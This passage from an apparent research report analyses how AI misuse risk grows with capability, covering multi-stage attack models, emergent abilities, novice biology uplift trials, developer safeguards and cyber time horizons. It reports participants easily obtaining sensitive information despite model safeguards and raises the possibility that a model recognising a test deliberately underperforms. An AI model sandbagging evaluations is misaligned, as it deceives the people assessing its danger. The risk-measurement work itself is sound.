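Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact overall chance of success even if the stages are not independent, because Anterola and colleagues define each probability as the chance of passing a stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded. They do assume independence when they estimate the numbers for cyberattacks, where they neglect correlation between stages and do not adjust the stage probabilities for the attacker's skill. They also treat different kinds of attack as separate, although success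 at one can make another easier. The estimates are sensitive to such choices. When they varied just two stages of one attack, its overall chance of success ranged from about 5 to 12 per cent.

### Linked errors and second chances

A model that ignores differences in skill among attackers will tend to underestimate their success. Suppose half of a group of attackers pass each stage 90 per cent of the time and the other half pass it 10 per cent of the time. The average for each stage is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages for two stages gives 25 per cent. The true figure is 41 per cent. Most of the attackers who reach the second stage are skilled, so 82 per cent of those who reach it pass. The gap can grow with the number of stages. In a 32-step task, if half the group succeed at 99 per cent of steps and half at 90 per cent, multiplying the averages gives 16 per cent, but the true figure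 is 38 per cent.

Being able to retry failed steps matters even more. If a person or an AI system notices a failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success, success per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Overall success on the 32-step task then rises from 3 to 72 per cent with no improvement in the underlying skill. In an extreme case, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps by sampling several answers for each step and taking a vote. The vote worked because the errors in different samples were not too closely correlated. If a model made the same mistake every time, the vote would select that mistake. A puzzle solver can also compare answers before committing to a move, whereas a mistake in the real world can alert a defender or use up materials.

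Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and, at each turn, told them which word to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted more errors into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. This happened even in larger models, but not in models trained to reason before answering. The effect makes no difference if the first mistake ends an attempt, but where mistakes are recoverable, it makes a second try less likely to succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, adds that failures cluster at certain stages and that coding agents show measurable signs of trouble before they fail. An overseer,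 or an agent that monitors itself, could use such signs to stop a run.

Results on software tasks indicate roughly how far real errors depart from the simple formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) showed a larger gap, with the 80 per cent tasks only a quarter to a sixth as long. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

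*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that this conclusion does not follow from the curve, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every 10 minutes of task length on hard tasks and with every 160 minutes on easy ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. The agent will complete half of all 30-minute tasks and 80 per cent of 7-minute tasks. The first length is more than four times the second, although the risk of failure per minute never changes within a task.

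Zhao cites a finding that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs of the same task in METR's data were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again. Ten attempts at one target are therefore less likely to produce at least one success than the average success rate would suggest if the attempts were independent.

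### Bottlenecks

A chain with one very weak step behaves differently from a chain of equal steps. The table shows overall success on an illustrative five-step task as four steps improve together while the fifth stays at 5 per cent, and then the result if the fifth rises to 50 per cent.

| Success on each of the other four steps | Overall, fifth step at 5% | Overall, fifth step at 50% |
|---|---|---|
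| 0.50 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 48% |

Overall success cannot exceed 5 per cent while the fifth step succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, however good the other steps become. Once the others are nearly perfect, further progress on them has almost no effect. When the fifth step improves, overall success jumps by an amount that depends on how reliable the others already are. If each of them has a success rate of 0.50, the jump is less than 3 percentage points, but at 0.99 it is 43. Years of progress on the other steps may therefore not change the number of successful attacks, yet still determine how much harm follows when the fifth step improves.

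A bottleneck only partly explains a sudden jump in success. The first column of results is flat only in comparison with the second. Success in it still rises about fifteenfold, from 0.3 to 5 per cent, which would matter a great deal for a harm that could kill very large numbers of people. The jump is also no more sudden than the improvement in the weak step. If that step improves over ten years, overall success rises over ten years too. A bottleneck can therefore explain why harm may start late, but not why it would then rise quickly.

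Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological misuse, which they model as a chain of six stages. They argue that AI has so far helped mainly with information, while physical materials and practical laboratory skill still limit overall success. But they warn against treating the weakest stage as a firm ceiling, because people may have more than one route through some stages. In an illustrative case, three independent routes that each work 5 per cent of the time raise the ceiling on overall success from 5 to 14 per cent. Automation could also turn a physical or practical obstacle into one that AI can help with, so they regard the protection from these obstacles as temporary and in need of monitoring.

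Bottlenecks are probably the strongest reason to doubt that all harms follow the same curve. A gain in general capability can ease the bottleneck for one kind of harm but not for another. Some bottlenecks may not depend on AI at all. For example, cheaper equipment could remove one while models stayed the same, which would appear as a vertical line on a graph of harm against capability.

### Many people and one bar

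The number of people able to attempt a harmful task can also change quickly. Suppose that skill in a population follows a bell curve, that the task requires skill three standard deviations above the average, and that AI raises everyone's skill by the same amount.

| Gain in skill (standard deviations) | Share above the bar | People above it in a million | Chance that at least one of ten people is above it |
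|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 1,350 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 22,750 | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 158,700 | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 500,000 | 99.9% |

In this illustration, the first standard deviation multiplies the number of capable people by 17, and the third multiplies it by only about 3 but adds far more people. The early figures depend heavily on assuming a bell curve, whose far tail is the hardest part to check.

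Each person in the example fails below a threshold of skill and succeeds above it. The total still rises smoothly because people cross the threshold at different times. If their skills varied only a tenth as much and the threshold stayed the same, almost nobody would cross it until AI had supplied nine tenths of the missing skill, and half the population would cross during the last tenth. Variety among targets also smooths the total, since some are easier than others. Anterola and colleagues' cyber model includes both kinds of variety, adding up harm across different attacks and five tiers of attacker, from states to unskilled people who make many attempts.

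The smoothing occurs only when many people make attempts. Fraud has many perpetrators, so a small increase in skill should cause a small increase in fraud. If only ten people in the world wanted to commit some crime, the last column of the table would apply. Observers might see no successes for a long time and then one, even though the probability of success had been rising all along.

It also assumes that AI adds to the skill people already have. If an AI system instead does the task itself, equally well for everybody, a person's effective skill is the higher of their own and the system's. The share of people above the bar stays at 0.13 per cent until the system reaches it, and then everyone with access is above it. Variation in people's skill therefore makes the rise in success much less gradual when a tool replaces their skill than when it assists them. This is a reason to expect harm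 to rise more steeply as AI systems become able to carry out whole tasks alone.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the abilities of language models appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In one of its dozens of examples, a test of simple arithmetic, the GPT-3 and Google LaMDA model families scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations respectively.

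Flat scores across model sizes can mislead researchers about whether a larger model will succeed. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with a similar design and far more computation.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. A model's chance of getting each token right may improve gradually, but if a test of long addition demands a perfect answer, the chance of passing is the per-token chance raised to the power of the answer's length. This is the chain formula with digits as steps. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring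 methods, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only when the model rated the correct option most likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens of each answer were wrong, and on this measure the GPT-3 family's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also asked many more questions and found that even the small models got some right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, for example, will answer about 3 per cent of five-digit problems correctly, and more often than not it will score zero on a 20-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that errors on successive tokens are not really independent, but treating them as independent still reproduced the published curves fairly well.

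Wei and colleagues raised the scoring problem in their original paper but thought it an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not help predict when an ability would appear. Later studies have mostly supported a middle position. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, the models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when the researchers rescored the exam questions to give credit for assigning more probability to the right answer.

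That result is evidence for a threshold, but not for a sudden jump. Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so someone watching from then on would have had time to respond. Before that point, scores were flat, and no one could have predicted the rise from them. All four sets of questions began to improve at nearly the same loss, which is weak evidence that related abilities share a threshold. The loss of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found has no equivalent on OpenAI's scale, because the two were measured on different text.

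Chance may be part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. At some model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A graph with one model at each size would have shown a sudden jump. The runs still split into two groups when the scoring gave partial credit, so the scoring had not caused the split.

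Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Attention determines which earlier tokens a language model uses when predicting the next one. In models with up to 410 million parameters, simple abilities such as repeating a sequence appeared abruptly, at random points in training, and earlier on average in larger models. Each appeared when the model learned the attention patterns that the task required. When the researchers copied those patterns into the version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, that version gained most of the ability, which showed that learning the patterns had been the bottleneck.

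These models were tiny and the tasks very simple, and many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which networks acquire separate skills one at a time, starting with the most frequently useful, while average performance improves smoothly. A complex ability that draws on hundreds of these skills might therefore grow gradually, unless one of them is essential to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations.

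### Predicting an ability before it appears

For safety, whether a jump can be predicted matters more than whether it is real. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without the extra training. Developers often increase computation by more than that between generations, so the method would give only a short warning.

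A newer method looks much further ahead. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made tests easier by degrees, for example by showing a model part of a worked solution. Models that scored near zero without help scored above zero with it, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers then fitted one curve to both computation and help. Leaving out the terms that set its floor and ceiling, it is

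$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of training computation, $H$ is the amount of help, and the $\beta$ values come from the data. Help and computation can stand in for each other in this formula. If showing half the solution were worth as much as ten times the computation, to take an illustrative figure, a small model's score with half the solution would predict the unaided score of a model ten times larger.

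Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict how a model trained with $10^{23}$ would score on school mathematics problems. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the larger model's actual score of 25.9 per cent. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

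This weakens the 2022 paper's claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities from smaller models. It suggests that when a model scores zero on a hazard test, evaluators should also measure how much help it still needs. But all three tests consisted of questions with known answers, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on long, multi-step tasks for AI agents. The method also cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

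Forecasts are also less reliable outside controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy often follows a simple function of computation when models are trained the same way, but that noisy scores and differences in training frequently break this pattern in practice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes extrapolation as difficult, even with carefully chosen scores. Bengio and colleagues add that scaling laws predict technical measurements, and that real-world performance may not rise smoothly with those measurements.

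### When an all-or-nothing score is the right one

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, answered the mirage argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He pointed out that someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak used the example of an athlete. With training, the height the athlete can jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle increases sharply. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether success requires reaching a fixed threshold.

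Many severe harms depend on completing every step of a task. If an attack needs all 32 of its steps, an attempt that completes 31 does little or none of the intended damage. In the illustrative chain at the start of this section, an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent per step would raise a partial-credit score by a tenth, but the number of successful attacks would rise 21-fold. That jump is not an artefact of the scoring, because expected harm depends on the chance of complete success. The formula should therefore use the strict score, which counts only complete successes.

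Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful for forecasting. If success per step rises smoothly, an evaluator can use it to estimate when success on the whole task will become likely, even before any attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues' figures show that, on one simulated network, models completed more and more of the 32 steps for well over a year before any model finished. Such an estimate requires a list of the steps, and Barak notes that people may not know how to divide a task into parts until someone has done the task. The estimate will also be wrong if errors are linked or the system can recover from them.

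A score that counts only complete success can mislead when harm begins at some other point. Thieves who obtain half of a company's records have already done damage, which partial credit would reflect better. A strict score can also mislead when a person supplies what the model lacks. If a model reliably completes 31 steps of a 32-step task and its user can do the last one, the model scores zero alone but the two succeed together, so a test of misuse has to score people working with the model. Small samples can also make an existing ability look absent. An evaluator who runs ten trials of a task that a model completes 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success.

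## Biological weapons: from test scores to laboratory work

A language model can answer questions about biology, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Researchers have measured how much AI helps with tasks ranging from written questions to an eight-week trial in which novices handled living cells. The measured effect shrinks as the tests get closer to physical work, and researchers disagree about why. Better models may change little if novices fail because they lack practical skill that text cannot supply, but could change a great deal if novices fail because the models of 2025 gave them bad advice.

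### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems that come up in virology experiments. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Scores have risen since. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for their developers, reports a score of about 61 per cent for the model that OpenAI released in November 2026, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

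Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a respondent has to identify all the correct ones to get credit. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 77 per cent of the time will get the whole question right about 21 per cent of the time, while someone who judges each correctly 92 per cent of the time will get it right about 61 per cent of the time. So although the model's score is nearly three times the experts', the difference in how accurately they judge individual statements may be much smaller.

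Recent gains are also uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. The *Safetywashing* study found that hazardous knowledge rose with general capability among models from 2024 and earlier. That trend can hold over several years even if a new flagship model does worse than the previous one on some biology tests. SecureBio's scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer, so they measure what the model knows, not how much help the public can get from it.

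### Novices working with AI at a computer

Testing a model alone cannot show whether an untrained person could use the information it provides. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, therefore compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without it. Another 47 people with technical training and programming skills worked on longer coding tasks. Most did a single task, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

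Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The multiplier is large partly because novices' accuracy without AI was low. A critical review, *Novice Uplift?*, puts it at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices got most of the answers wrong even with AI. The ratio of these rounded figures is 3.4, so the multiplier of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences among tasks.

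The models often scored higher alone than novices did after working with them for hours, so in many cases a novice would have done better by copying the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best available help from the models. If so, uplift could grow as people get used to AI, even if no company released a better model.

The study has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. A few found some of the questions online. On one long task, everyone received the scientific paper behind the problem, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. Most importantly, nobody had to carry out an experiment. Developers' safeguards made little difference to the result, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models.

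### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

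The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

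Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

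AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and free of contamination. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant, with success rates of 79.7 and 62.5 per cent. The AI group also completed the task about six days sooner.

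People with AI tended to get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with AI than without it completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. For each of the four tasks, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that AI helped people to progress. One would expect this pattern if AI makes many steps easier but leaves a difficult one almost unchanged.

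Participants with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate AI's value to novices because experts write the questions. Unlike experts, novices may not know which details to include in a question or be able to recognise a bad answer. They also acknowledge that their trial may understate what novices with more practice in using AI could do.

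### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the whole trial completed all three central tasks. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the numbers were low partly because participants had to succeed at all three tasks, and adds that with about 76 people in each group, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

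Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Both they and the experts they surveyed overestimated how many would succeed. Hong's team calculates that, at the actual success rates, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.5 per cent.

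The result is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable 40 per cent of novices to finish, but weak evidence that they had no effect. If a doubling of the success rate carried over to real attempts, expected harm would double, even though most attempts would still fail.

Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a single statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. They put the probability that AI helps at 85.5 per cent and consider an effect larger than 2.6-fold unlikely.

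The model's estimate for completing the central sequence was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI made each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the gains would compound to make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely. The estimated gain was probably smaller because AI helped most with cell culture, which more than half of novices succeeded at without it, and not with finishing molecular cloning, which few succeeded at. With everything else unchanged, the gain in cell culture would have raised the number of completions from five to about six.

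### Where the attempts failed

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out why AI had not helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on molecular cloning, which begins with planning done entirely at a computer and only then requires manual skill. The table covers the 77 participants who had AI.

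| Stage of the cloning task | People | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 | |
| Started the task | 60 | 78% |
| Had a workable plan at their last attempt | 29 | 48% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The original analysis had made the hands-on work look like a much bigger obstacle. Of the 60 people who started, it counted 56 as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at only 21 per cent (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and that the notebooks often showed them using the wrong ones. Among people whose plan could have worked, the success rate was 41 per cent.

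Judging by these counts, bad plans and failures at the bench seem to have mattered about equally. If all 60 people who started had had workable plans and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. If everyone who did have a workable plan had succeeded at the bench, 29 would have finished. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a better plan.

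The counts also cover only people with AI, so they do not measure uplift. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the recount cast doubt on that kind of measure. Researchers would have to recount the internet group in the same way to find out whether AI improved people's plans or made them worse.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that older models made in the trial. The older models also gave much less reliable answers when people asked poor questions, which novices often do. This is the best reason in the biology evidence to think the trial's result is already out of date. But it compares the models' answers and does not show how many more novices would succeed by following them.

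### Tacit knowledge and judgement

The competing explanation is *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years of practice.

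Jia and colleagues accept that lacking this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they doubt that causing harm always requires it. They conclude that lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. Most of those students had teachers and colleagues, though, so the figures are better evidence of how many people can learn with support than of what somebody could learn alone.

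The Active Site trial gives some support to each side. Its researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. On the other hand, so many people failed the introductory exercise, measuring small volumes of liquid, that on the second day the researchers eased the requirement for moving on to other tasks. The popularity of YouTube suggests people can learn some manual skills by watching. If so, the internet group had that help too, leaving less for AI to add.

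Judgement may be harder to supply, because AI models lack some of it themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They showed AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked which experiment to do next. They based the scoring criteria on what each laboratory decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of these criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it.

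GPT-6 Astra scores far above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model can answer a well-posed question much better than it can decide which question to ask. A trained biologist could supply the missing hint, but a beginner often could not. The same model may therefore help people with some training more than it helps complete novices, and trials restricted to novices would not detect this difference. *LabBench* is a small test, and each agent tried each task only once. A laboratory's actual decision also may not always have been the only good one.

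In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a larger test of related skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes its 100 tasks, in which agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. This work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built around figures from published papers may miss. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performed better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses. A novice needs help interpreting such data when an experiment goes wrong, so progress on these tasks is probably a better guide to laboratory uplift than a slightly higher score on a knowledge test.

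### What a new trial would need to show

Repeating the cloning task with current models would help separate the two explanations. If weak models were the main problem in 2025, many more than 29 out of 77 people should now have workable plans, and about two fifths of them should succeed. If manual skill is the limit, more people will have workable plans, but the number who succeed in the laboratory will stay close to 12. Researchers would have to record plans and laboratory results separately, including for an internet-only group.

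Measuring the effect on the whole workflow would take far more people. If 6.6 per cent of novices still succeeded without AI and AI doubled that rate, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test like the one Hong and colleagues used. That is more than three times the size of the 2025 groups. A longer trial might need fewer people, because more of them would have time to finish.

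Even a clear increase would not directly measure the danger. The 2025 participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. They also did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project, and the researchers had simplified some of them. A real attempt would be harder in each of these ways, so completion rates in such a trial will tend to overstate how often novices would succeed outside it. The trial doesn't necessarily overstate how much AI helps, however, because AI might also help people with the parts that were left out.

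### Developers' decisions

AI companies had to decide on safeguards before most of this evidence existed. Anthropic ran its own trials, in which novices worked on exercises about acquiring biological weapons. An online lesson, *Dual-Use Risk*, gives Anthropic's 2025 result as a 2.53-fold uplift. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in these trials notable, but point out that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10. With groups that small, the true effect could have been very different from the measured one.

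Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, aimed mainly at biological weapons. The company described this as a precaution, because better test results meant that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, treating it as having High capability in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

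Both companies therefore acted once they could no longer rule out danger, well before anyone could demonstrate it. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in Active Site's trial, which found no clear effect on completing the workflow. That result does not show the precaution was a mistake, since the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. But the date on which a company declares a threshold crossed is poor evidence of when the potential for harm rose. Such a declaration also does not guarantee that safeguards apply everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap that ended in April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that August.

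The companies also have a higher threshold. Anthropic's threshold concerns whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. The company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, objects that the conclusion depends mostly on human judgement and that fewer than ten experts may have been involved, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

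Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggest that the missing element was judgement. *CB Threat Models* describes a planning exercise that biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise did with or without the model's help. Expert graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was credible in practice. The model tended to make plans too complicated and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. These failures resemble those in *LabBench*, and they occurred in a model with a great deal of knowledge.

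OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also distinguishes a High level of biological capability from a Critical one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both new models reach High for biology and chemistry but Critical for cybersecurity. Results fell slightly on the tests for High biological capability and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the models reach Critical in biology but is not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

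OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to search for dangerous new ideas by giving GPT-6.2 Astra simple, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Two experts are too few to be conclusive, but their finding is consistent with the other evidence of weak judgement.

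One model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking but only High for biology, which is evidence against the idea that every harm follows the same curve. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI defines the levels separately for each domain, and Critical may not represent the same amount of danger in both.

### Lag or bottleneck

On written tests, models' biological ability has broadly risen with their general capability. Uplift, the improvement people get from using a model, also rose with capability on computer tasks, though novices' poor use of the models reduced it. In the laboratory, uplift was far behind by mid-2025. This might be a simple lag, in which case laboratory results will repeat the rise in test scores a few years later. Or a bottleneck might be limiting uplift, in which case it will stay low until that bottleneck eases.

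The trial's results fit a bottleneck better. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 steps but behind at the one that completed the cloning task. However, the recount shows that poor advice from the models caused part of this bottleneck, and general progress may since have removed much of that part. If so, current models should produce more uplift than the trial measured. Going by the cloning counts, successes would have about doubled, from 12 to 25, if everyone who started had planned perfectly. Beyond that, better advice would add little until people improved at the physical work.

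Automation could change the physical work. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work without guidance, including operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility that few people could use, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would indicate a worrying level of uplift. If AI could run such a facility reliably, people with access to it would need much less manual skill, and a trial of novices working by hand would not detect the change.

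## Cyberattacks: steady trends and first complete intrusions

A biological attack requires physical work, but most of a cyberattack takes place on computers, where an AI system can do the work itself. Evaluators can therefore test a model on a whole attack in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network, as well as on separate skills. In tests of separate skills, the length of hacking task that models can complete has grown fairly steadily since 2023, but complete intrusions on the best-known range stayed at zero until spring 2026 and then rose quickly.

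### Time horizons for hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested frontier models since 2023. It has a suite of 96 self-contained tasks, most of which require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert and uses these times to calculate models' time horizons. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

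AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These rates correspond to 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth per year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's results on software tasks imply 4.2 months for roughly the same period. Epoch AI's index of general capability also began to rise faster in September 2024, so we would expect this acceleration if hacking skill follows general capability.

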